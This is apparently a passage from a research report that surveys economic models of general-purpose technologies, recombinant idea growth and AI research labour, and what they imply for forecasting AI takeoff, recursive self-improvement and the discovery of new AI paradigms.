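The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard historical case in articles published in 1990 and 1991. Thomas Edison's company opened a large central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied under 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900. By 1930, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, they supplied over 80 per cent.

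Much of the delay came from how factories were laid out. A steam engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so manufacturers had to place each machine according to how much power it needed. Many textile firms first used an electric motor just to turn the same shafts. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) finds that American productivity growth began to rise only after 1915, when separate motors and central power grids spread. That was more than thirty years after the New York power station opened.

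Jovanovic and Rousseau compare electricity with information technology. They date the start of each era to when the technology had reached 1 per cent of its possible use in the median industry.

| | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| End of rapid adoption | About 1929 | Not yet reached when they wrote |
| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | About 10-fold over the twentieth century | About 10,000-fold, 1960–1999 |
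| Productivity growth early in the era | Lower than in the preceding decades | Lower, with a stronger slowdown |

They conclude that the two eras support David's account of a slow start followed by faster growth. However, the technology that improved faster also spread more slowly through industry. They suggest that one reason is that buyers can save money by waiting when prices fall so quickly. The same could happen with a new AI paradigm. A developer that expects much better chips for the paradigm next year has a reason to delay buying, even if current chips would already be useful.

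### Doubts about the slump

Information technology is an awkward case for the theory because American productivity growth had already been falling for more than a decade by 1971. The new technology may have prolonged the slowdown, but it probably did not start it. Economists disagree about its contribution. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite one study that attributes a large part of the slowdown to it and another that argues the opposite.

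Other technologies fit the pattern even less well. Bekar and colleagues find no clear slump and surge after railways, iron steamships, lasers or biotechnology. They explain that lasers fitted into the existing economy without requiring much change. Even for electricity, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) find only modest productivity gains, and they question whether the whole theory is useful.

Bekar and colleagues, who developed some of the later models, reply that a general-purpose technology does not have to cause a slump. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because it is then consistent with a slump, a surge or neither. A forecaster would need to know beforehand how much a technology requires the rest of the economy to change.

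*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that part of the slump may also come from how statisticians measure productivity. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, reorganisation and new processes. National accounts include the hours spent on this work but largely miss the assets it creates, so measured productivity falls. Later, these uncounted assets help produce goods, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, completing the J-shaped curve.

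In the numerical example of the two-phase cycle, output fell from 100 to 90 because ten people were developing components. If statisticians counted those components as output worth 10, they would record no fall. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after correcting for hidden investment, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure, and that software was the main source of the difference. The delay is still real after this correction, because consumers have to wait for the goods.

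### A newcomer that starts ten times worse

A new AI paradigm would need chips that suit its calculations, software tools, data in the right form and staff with the right skills. The incumbent already has all four. If performance depends on the product of the four, small disadvantages compound into a large one. A newcomer whose chips, tools, data and staff were each 56 per cent as good as the incumbent's would start with about a tenth of the incumbent's performance, even if its idea were just as good.

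Suppose such a newcomer improves 16-fold a year, as its complements catch up and researchers find the easy refinements, while the incumbent improves fourfold. The newcomer then gains on the incumbent by a factor of four each year, and the time until it overtakes is

years to crossover = ln(initial gap) ÷ ln(newcomer's yearly factor ÷ incumbent's yearly factor)

With these numbers, ln 10 ÷ ln 4 gives about 1.7 years. By then the incumbent has improved 10-fold and the newcomer 100-fold. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows.

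| Change to the example | Years to crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| The newcomer starts 100 times worse | 3.3 |
| The newcomer improves only eightfold a year | 3.3 |
| The newcomer improves only fivefold a year | 10.3 |
| The newcomer makes no progress in the first year, while it waits for chips | 3.7 |
| The incumbent has reached its ceiling and no longer improves | 0.8 |

A one-year wait for chips delays the crossover by two years, because the incumbent improves during the wait and widens the initial gap from tenfold to fortyfold. The newcomer's growth rate matters even more. A better paradigm that improves only slightly faster than the incumbent could take longer to catch up than most takeoff forecasts cover.

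Someone tracking only the best available system would see nothing unusual for the first 1.7 years. Progress would then speed up from fourfold to 16-fold a year, but performance would not jump. After three years the best system would be about 410 times as good as at the start, compared with 64 times if the newcomer had never appeared. A takeoff model that represented the discovery as an immediate jump in A would get the date and shape of the change wrong.

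This example uses Carlaw and Lipsey's switching rule but adds a large initial gap. In their simulation, a new technology starts almost level with the incumbent, and only a small random difference in how well it suits each facility can put it behind. A modeller who used their equations for AI would have to add a starting penalty.

### From an economy to a laboratory

In the two-phase cycle, output falls when workers leave production because it has to be produced anew every year. Software has no exact counterpart to this fall, since efficiency stays where it is when researchers leave and only its growth slows. If λ is 0.5 and a laboratory moves a fifth of its researchers from the incumbent to the newcomer, progress on the incumbent slows by about a tenth, which reduces its yearly improvement from fourfold to about 3.5-fold. The laboratory's best system would still get better throughout the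 transition.

The waiting problem is also smaller where one organisation controls both sides. A laboratory that owns its models, tools and training data can pay for all of them together, without waiting for another firm to invest. The problem is harder to solve for chips, because a chip designer has little reason to serve an approach that has no customers yet, and researchers cannot test that approach at scale without suitable chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show that a binding contract between the two sides would raise investment by both. A rich laboratory could offer such a contract by ordering the chips in advance, much as the Defense Department did.

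The historical delays are far too long to use directly for AI. On Carlaw and Lipsey's curve, a technology delivers about 0.13 per cent of its potential gain in its first five years, and takes 63 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. A new AI paradigm that did the same in two years would spread about 30 times as fast. Much of the old delay came from rebuilding factories and wiring homes, which a laboratory does not have to do to use a new training method. The laboratory may still have to wait for chips, and an AI workforce that could write new software tools in a week would not shorten that wait by much. Estimates of the delay should therefore be based on how long each complement, such as chips or software tools, takes to develop, especially the slowest.

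In these models, research effort does not affect when a new technology appears. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, new technologies arrive from outside the model. In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, laboratories invent them, and more research makes the next one potentially better, but its arrival date depends on a random draw, as in the two-state model of growth regimes. A takeoff model would therefore need a separate equation for the arrival rate, and the delay would begin only after the discovery.

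## New ideas from combinations of old ones

Most inventions combine things that people already have. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, better metalworking and a wine press. Economists have built growth models on this observation. These models explain where new technologies come from, so they might supply the arrival-rate equation that models of general-purpose technologies lack.

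### More pairs than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station cross-pollinates existing varieties to get new ones. If any two ideas can be paired, A ideas make

number of pairs = A(A − 1) ÷ 2

Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make almost half a million. If every pair produced a new idea, ten ideas would become 55 after one round of pairing, 1,495 after two and more than a million after three. Even if only a small, fixed fraction of pairs produced one, the number of ideas would eventually outgrow any exponential.

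Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since they will never run short of potential ideas. As a simplified example, suppose one pair of ideas in 100 is useful, and an economy can test five pairs a year for each idea it already has. With ten ideas, it can test 50 pairs, which is more than exist. With 100 ideas, it tests 500 of the 4,950 pairs and finds five new ideas, so the stock grows by 5 per cent. With 1,000 ideas, it tests 5,000 pairs and finds 50 new ideas, again 5 per cent. At that point, growth would rise to 50 per cent if the economy could test ten times as many pairs a year, but having ten times as many untested pairs would make no difference.

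AI research may face the same limit, because a bigger AI workforce can easily propose new combinations of architectures, training methods and data but still needs computing power to test them. To speed up discovery, that workforce would have to choose better what to test or learn more from small experiments.

### The best recipe so far

The number of combinations doesn't measure how good they are. Jones repeats a story that George Akerlof, hearing Romer present such calculations, asked whether most of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, which Jones builds on, treats each idea's quality as a draw from a probability distribution. In the model, people use only the best idea they have found so far.

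After K independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The distribution determines how large the improvement is. Kortum used a Pareto distribution, in which

chance that an idea is better than x = x^(−a)

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail, so outstanding ideas are more common. The productivity of the best of K ideas grows in proportion to K^(1/a). If a is 3 and the number of ideas tried grows by 6 per cent a year, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year.

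Outstanding ideas are much rarer if productivity follows a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential. The best of K ideas then has a productivity of only about ln K, which is 6.9 for a thousand ideas and 13.8 for a million, so doubling productivity here takes a thousand times as many ideas.

Jones shows that growth can still continue if people combine ideas. In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes.

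| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

Doubling the number of ingredients, N, squares the number of recipes. This doubles the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore the productivity of the best recipe. If N grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity. N grows according to the idea production function, with N in place of A, so long-run growth still depends on how fast research effort grows.

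The outcome is sensitive to the shape of the tail, as Jones shows for several distributions.

| Distribution of payoffs | Best of K recipes grows like | If recipes grow exponentially | If ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln(ln K) | Growth rate falls to zero | Growth rate falls to zero |
| Exponential | ln K | Growth rate falls to zero | Steady growth |
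| Normal (bell curve) | √(ln K) | Growth rate falls to zero | Steady growth |
| Lognormal (the logarithm is normal) | e^√(ln K) | Growth rate falls to zero | Accelerating growth |
| Pareto | K^(1/a) | Steady growth | Explosive growth |

The last two columns differ in how many recipes researchers can evaluate. Jones assumes that they learn the value of every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible, whereas Weitzman treats evaluation as the bottleneck. Forty ingredients already make about a trillion recipes. Jones defends his assumption by suggesting that people can dismiss bad ideas at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. This may hold for some AI research, but a bad training method can look promising until someone has paid for the training run. If testing capacity grows only exponentially, the third column applies, and growth becomes very slow when the tail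 is thin.

### Evidence from patents

Patent counts are a rough test of the two models. With Pareto payoffs, each new record is on average the same percentage improvement, so steady growth needs only a constant number of new records each year. With exponential payoffs, a new record exceeds the old one by 1 unit on average, which is a 14 per cent gain when the old record is 6.9 but only 7 per cent when it is 13.9. Steady growth then requires an increasing number of new records each year.

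American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, and Kortum set out to explain this stability. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law may account for part of the rise, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified as those whose text was unlike that of earlier patents but related to that of later ones. The yearly number of breakthrough patents rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, and more than 20-fold over the whole century.

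This fits the thin-tailed model better, but only loosely. Breakthrough patents collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while income per person grew much more steadily.

Other patent studies look at recombination directly. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013), who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the nineteenth century to over 75 per cent in recent decades. More than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Jones also cites Youn and colleagues (2015) as further patent evidence that combinations matter.

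These figures suggest that recombination is common, but patents mostly record combinations that someone thought worth protecting. They do not show how many others failed, so we can learn little from them about how much effort it takes to find a useful combination. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks in a paper on recombination whether it sustains progress or crowds out fundamentally new ideas. The figures do not settle this question, because the share of combinations could rise in either case.

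### Predicting which combinations will work

If testing is the bottleneck, a tool that predicts which combinations are worth testing could speed up research. Suppose 1 per cent of 4,950 pairs are useful, and an AI system flags 90 per cent of the useful pairs and 5 per cent of the useless ones. Researchers who test only the flagged pairs find about 45 useful ones in 290 tests, or one in every six or seven, compared with about one in 100 without the system.

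Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a growth model around such tools. Each researcher can draw on only A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1, because nobody can keep up with everything. The number of combinations available to her is Z = 2^(A^φ), and total research output is

new ideas per year = b · R^λ · (Z^θ − 1) ÷ θ

Here b is a constant, and θ measures how much additional combinations increase discoveries. As θ approaches zero, this equation becomes the idea production function with β = 1 − φ. Jones's equation is therefore a special case in which the number of combinations grows but the extra ones lead to very few additional discoveries.

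AI could raise φ by improving literature search, which would give each researcher access to more of what others know. It could also raise θ by improving prediction. The table shows how much a small change in θ can matter when φ = 0.5 and b · R^λ = 1.

| Existing ideas | Ideas each researcher can use | Yearly growth, θ = 0 | Yearly growth, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
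| 1,600 | 40 | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 6,400 | 80 | 0.9% | 40% |
| 25,600 | 160 | 0.4% | 2,560% |

With θ at 0.1, growth slows at first and then explodes, even though the number of researchers stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that θ falls towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the search space eventually becomes too complex for any tool. A better predictor then speeds up growth only for a while, whereas a higher φ affects the long-run rate.

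There is some reason to expect θ to fall. If only one pair in 10,000 were useful, the AI system in the earlier example would need about 560 tests for each success instead of six or seven. But predictors may also improve, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Writing later in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of combinatorial search, and say they restrict themselves to steady growth as a form of discipline. Takeoff modellers who borrow these equations should therefore not treat explosive growth, or its absence, as a finding.

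Even a good predictor's hypotheses need some testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) concludes that the gains from AI-generated hypotheses may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

Prediction may also help least with the untried approaches that a new paradigm would come from. The 2026 paper by Agrawal and colleagues cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as the main proof that AI can help design candidates for testing. AlphaFold learned from a large body of data on known proteins. The paper assumes that for roughly the next ten years human judgment will remain important for tasks such as forming new explanations, especially where data are sparse. That assumption may be wrong, but data on an untried approach to AI are sparse by definition.

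A predictor could even steer researchers towards questions close to what is already known. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, knowledge under some conditions expands in uniform "stepping stones", with each step exactly at the limit of what the AI can handle. A series of equal steps resembles refinement more than discovery, though Gans does not find that AI always makes research less ambitious.

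### Where a jump could come from

On average, progress in all these models follows a smooth curve. But Jones (2005), quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, pointed out that there is no reason why research productivity should be a smooth function of the stock of ideas. Some ideas might set off a domino-like series of further discoveries. A recombination model needs an extra assumption to produce such a series.

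A model by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman might seem to do without one. Stuart Kauffman, a biologist, uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, the model treats innovation as a random process, in which any pair of components has some chance of producing a new one and larger combinations have a lower chance:

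expected new components = (chance per pair × pairs) + (chance per triple × triples) + …

Suppose there are ten components and each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of producing another. If only pairs can combine, the number of components first doubles after about 108 years, the next three doublings take 52, 25 and 13 years, and the number becomes infinite after 211 years. If triples can also combine, and are a hundredth as likely as pairs to produce a new component, the number becomes infinite sooner, and triples contribute more than pairs once there are over 302 components.

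Koppl and colleagues offer this long wait followed by an explosion as a possible explanation of the industrial revolution. The explosion looks like a sudden break on a graph covering thousands of years, but nothing special happens in the model at any one date. If only pairs of components can be combined, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the number of components, which is close to Roodman's smooth curve with B = 1. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a jump within a takeoff of a few years.

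Heavy-tailed payoffs can produce large jumps. The table gives the chance that a new record is at least twice, or at least ten times, as good as the last.

| Distribution of payoffs | At least twice as good | At least ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, old record 6.9 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 13% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, a = 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 0.5 | 71% | 32% |

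These jumps raise only the level of technology. With a = 1, a tenfold jump makes the next record ten times harder to find, because later ideas come from the same distribution but must beat a higher standard. Research slows after a lucky draw, as it did when A jumped tenfold in the doubling-time rule.

Adding a missing ingredient can change later progress, but only if it improves many recipes at once. Jones leaves this possibility for future work, because he assumes that the payoffs of recipes are independent even if they share most of their ingredients. In his model, adding an eleventh ingredient doubles the number of recipes from 1,024 to 2,048 but raises the best payoff only from 6.9 to 7.6.

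Suppose instead that recipes containing the eleventh ingredient have an average payoff ten times as high. Before the ingredient arrived, the next recipe had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record. The first recipe with the new ingredient has a 1 in 2 chance. After 30 such recipes, the best payoff is about 34, and after all 1,024 it is about 69. By then, the chance that the next recipe sets a record has fallen back to about 1 in 1,000.

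This looks much more like a paradigm. The result resembles Olsson's cycle of exhaustion and renewal, but it also explains why the stock of opportunities refills. The modeller still has to assume the tenfold advantage.

**A connectivity threshold** is another possible source of jumps. Percolation theory studies when scattered points join into a connected path. On a large square grid where each square is open or blocked at random, the open squares form separate islands when they make up less than about 59 per cent of the grid. Slightly above that share, one connected region stretches across the grid. Near the threshold, opening a single square can join two large islands.

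Silverberg and Verspagen (2005) apply this to technology in *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces*. In their model, researchers search at random near the current frontier and can get stuck if everything nearby is blocked. Searching over a wider radius makes this less likely and raises the average rate of innovation until it reaches a plateau. Evaluation that takes fewer resources could have a similar effect in AI by letting researchers test ideas that differ a lot from the present approach.

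The model was meant to explain evidence that innovations arrive in tighter clusters than chance would produce, and that a few matter far more than the rest. If that is right, a Poisson process with a constant h would understate how often paradigms come in quick succession. A later version, *Self organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, lets firms move to whichever nearby region has had the most recent progress. AI laboratories that copy each other's latest successes may behave similarly, leaving few people to explore regions where nothing has worked yet.

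### Which combinations change later progress

In a takeoff model, recombination can make the arrival rate of new paradigms depend on research effort. Suppose researchers add 50 ingredients a year, and one in 500 improves every recipe that contains it. New paradigms then arrive at a rate of h = 0.1 a year. If AI systems add ingredients ten times as fast, h rises to 1, provided that useful ingredients do not become rarer and there is enough computing power to test them.

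The one in 500 and the tenfold advantage are assumptions, not results of the theory. In Jones's model, every ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so a minor adjustment to a training method adds as many recipes as a new architecture. The modeller therefore has to decide how often an ingredient changes the payoffs of later research, and by how much.

Researchers may not need to know in advance which ingredients are special. In the example with the eleventh ingredient, five tests have a 97 per cent chance of producing a record if the ingredient is special, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if it is ordinary. Screening 500 new ingredients at five tests each would take 2,500 tests, far fewer than the number of possible recipes.

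But this works only if the advantage is visible from the start. If a new approach will eventually be ten times better but starts ten times worse because it lacks suitable chips and tools, its first recipes will have the same payoffs as ordinary ones. Five tests would almost certainly miss it, and so would a predictor trained on their results.

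## How AI research labour affects discovery

The recombination model assumes that AI labour speeds up discovery as it does other tasks. AI systems might instead be very good at refinement and add little to discovery. A takeoff would then use up the improvements available within the present paradigm, and progress would stall until people found the next one. A model with a single technology level cannot represent separate effects on refinement and discovery. Two models from 2026 split that level up.

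### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given enough time. AI agents, meaning systems that work through a task on their own, pick faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

apples left = s · e^(−H−G) + (1 − s) · e^(−H)

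Here s is the share of apples within the agents' reach. H and G measure how much people and agents, respectively, have searched. Each equals the money spent times the rate at which it yields apples. Both kinds of search use up the low apples in the first term, but only human search uses up the high apples in the second.

Suppose agents can reach only 40 per cent of the apples, however long they search. If people have already picked 63 per cent (H = 1), agents can cut the remaining 37 per cent to 22, and running them again finds nothing more. People remove the same fraction of what is left for each unit of effort before and after the agents' turn. If that fraction is 10 per cent a year, the agents save just under five years of human work, and progress then returns to its old pace. In this model, each generation of agents produces a single jump in progress, rather than the lasting acceleration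 that most takeoff models predict from AI labour.

A developer does best to spend on agents first, then use the rest of its budget on people. If agents find apples at a tenth of what it costs people, the developer should switch once agents have picked about 83 per cent of the apples they can reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimate agents' reach in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another, so the figure is very rough. They also expect total progress to look smooth, because developers release new models so often that the separate jumps are hard to distinguish.

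To model self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the agents' reach grow with the harvest:

next generation's reach = b · (apples picked so far − a minimum)

With no further human work, progress sustains itself if

b × density of apples just above the present reach > 1

where the density is the number of new apples that each extra unit of height brings within reach. If the product is 1.2, a rise of one unit leads to a rise of 1.2, then 1.44, and so on. If it is 0.9, the rises shrink and add up to ten units in all. Whether AI takes off therefore depends on how many fairly easy improvements nobody has found yet.

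In Cunningham and Shetty's model, possible discoveries are apples on a tree that never grows. They mention that each human discovery makes room for agents to find more, but they leave this out of the equations. A new paradigm would be a new tree with its own easy discoveries, so agents would get another jump each time someone introduced one.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Agents are abundant in the apple-picking model, but running them takes computing power. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for this. It holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, while software progress improves both capability and efficiency. Greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do, and greater efficiency increases the work each chip does on the tasks AI can do.

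Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks hold everything else up. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. For progress to keep accelerating, both of these ratios must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

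The first is the familiar r, measured on the cost of running AI instead of training it. In the second, σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for a lack of work on another. At σ = 0, extra work cannot make up for the lack at all. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, halving the human-only share raises the maximum research output possible with unlimited AI labour almost sixfold.

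Research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold, so the efficiency returns are just above 1. For capability, Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizons to software. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

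| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations (last row). Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published estimates. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations. No simulation accelerates when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, while 85 per cent do when it is in the fastest fifth.

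New paradigms fit badly into this model. Efficiency and capability both rise with one underlying technology level, so the model could represent a discovery only as a jump in that level. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at a task people already do. The capability estimate is also based on METR's timings of skilled people completing 96 tasks. A discovery that nobody has made has no completion time, so the data include no such tasks.

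### Growth spurts

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, gives one reason why progress might accelerate and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises this only to 1.98, and no improvement to that process can take it past 2. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

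According to the paper, AI agents will probably help most with research whose results take few resources to check, such as finding ways to run an existing model faster. They will probably help least with architectures, which take many more resources to test. New paradigms are more likely to involve work that is hard to test in this way.

It also roughly estimates how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. To reach that threshold, research effort would have to rise by 15 per cent for each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold speed-up from using AI. Even that figure, which is too high according to the paper, works out at 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. The rise per point is probably increasing, though, and in a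 separate note for METR two of the economists write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What agents have found so far

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes across 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty count four recent records that credit help from AI systems. The table compares two of these records with some of the human contributions.

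| Change | Found by | Gain in speed or training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two known techniques, added together | People | 32% |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network's weights | People | 21% |
| Connections between layers, borrowed from computer vision | People | 8% |
| Faster library calls in place of Python loops | AI-assisted | 1.2% |
| Two chip operations merged into one | AI-assisted | 0.9% |

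Comparing the sizes of the gains is unfair to the AI systems, because they arrived after people had found most of the easy improvements. Size is also a poor guide to how fundamental an advance is, since the largest gain in the table came from techniques that were already known. Muon stands out because developers of much larger models adopted it. But even Muon trains the same kind of network as before, so on a strict definition it is a refinement, and the speedrun contains no clear example of a new paradigm from people or AI.

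The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar experiment, called autoresearch, in March 2026. Over about two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model and found about 20 that worked together, cutting training time by about 11 per cent. Most were adjustments to existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty report that Karpathy called the gains real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

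Later experiments show agents refining more skilfully. In *AlphaLab* (2026), three models competed to train a small language model in 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a recipe that the other two did not, but it combined Muon with another known technique, and Claude Opus 4.6 got a better result without that recipe. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, in which Kimi K3 built its own testing tool and used it to run about ninety screening experiments and set all 19 of its confirmed records. Better screening also helps discovery, but a count of records cannot show whether they came from refinement or discovery.

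METR (2026) proposes measuring how far such gains go by finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. On the speedrun, it estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder points out that the study covers agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool.

All these tasks come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in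 much the same ways.

The agents failed at pursuing ideas rather than at producing them. Their first proposals closely resembled the original authors' proposals, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their ideas on tiny datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They responded to bad reviews by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. Finding a new paradigm requires persisting through poor early results, which these agents did not do. The evidence is thin because it comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

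### Why agents might soon discover too

None of these results is a lasting limit, because the models change every few months. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026 on a benchmark that systems have to work out by trial and error, up from 1.5 per cent for its predecessor, the model in the Kirgis study. Research judgment also seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which an April 2026 model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

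Refinement could also lead to discovery by accident. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might come across a much more efficient way to learn, such as one that lets a model keep updating itself after release. And agents reduce the time lost when an idea fails, so a researcher who would never spend a year on an unlikely idea may let an agent spend a week on it.

Some people in the industry expect much more than this. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. But the successor could belong to the same paradigm, so even a correct forecast would not show whether AI can discover new ones. The Anthropic comparison has a similar weakness, since it covers choices that come up in ordinary AI research. There is a good case that agents will contribute something to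 discovery within a few years, but very little evidence on whether they will speed it up as much as they speed up refinement.

### Why laboratories may neglect discovery

Discovery also depends heavily on what developers tell their agents to do. *The Direction of Innovation*, a 2017 paper by the economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, shows that competition can push firms towards the wrong projects by leading them to race each other to easy inventions and to undervalue inventions from which others will profit.

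In a simplified example devised for this report, one laboratory is already working on a refinement worth 10. A laboratory working alone has an 80 per cent chance of finding this refinement within a year. A second laboratory can either join the race, with an even chance of winning, or attempt a discovery worth 60. The attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of success, and rivals would copy the discovery and take half its value.

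| The second laboratory's choice | Expected gain to everyone | Expected gain to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Join the race to refine | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Try for a discovery | 6 | 3 |

The second laboratory joins the race to make the refinement, although its work adds little. The refinement would probably have been made anyway, and most of what the laboratory expects to gain would otherwise have gone to its rival. It would choose discovery instead if it could keep more than 80 per cent of the discovery's value, perhaps by keeping the method secret.

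Suppose AI agents raise each laboratory's chance of finding the refinement to 99 per cent. A second laboratory then adds almost nothing to the chance that the refinement is found, but competing for it is worth 5 to that laboratory, slightly more than before. Faster refinement alone therefore does not push laboratories towards discovery while there are still refinements worth competing for. If agents also doubled the chance of a discovery, trying for one would be worth 6 and the laboratory would switch. A modest improvement in AI's ability to discover could therefore have a large effect by changing what laboratories work on.

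Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani reach a related conclusion in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021). In their model, too many researchers crowd into the most rewarding areas because each ignores the opportunities they take from others. Takeoff models do not yet include researchers' choices of area, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as future work.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

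Even a laboratory that wants to make discoveries needs computing power to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. The answer depends on another elasticity of substitution, σ, this one between researchers and experiment compute. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but computing power does not, assuming the two start out equally important.

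| σ | Research effort after labour grows 100-fold | Condition for software alone to explode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | β < 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | β < 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | λα > β |
| 2.58 | 35 times | λ > β |

The condition β < 0 means that ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is below 1, limited computing power therefore almost certainly prevents an explosion from software alone.

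One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. On that basis σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute replace each other easily. But the models also grew, so experiments at close to the size of a company's best model became more expensive. If research depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

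The data cannot show which version is right, because they cover only 27 company-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed much over time, both estimates could be badly off. Davidson and colleagues find in their own model that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough, so a low σ would not necessarily rule out such growth.

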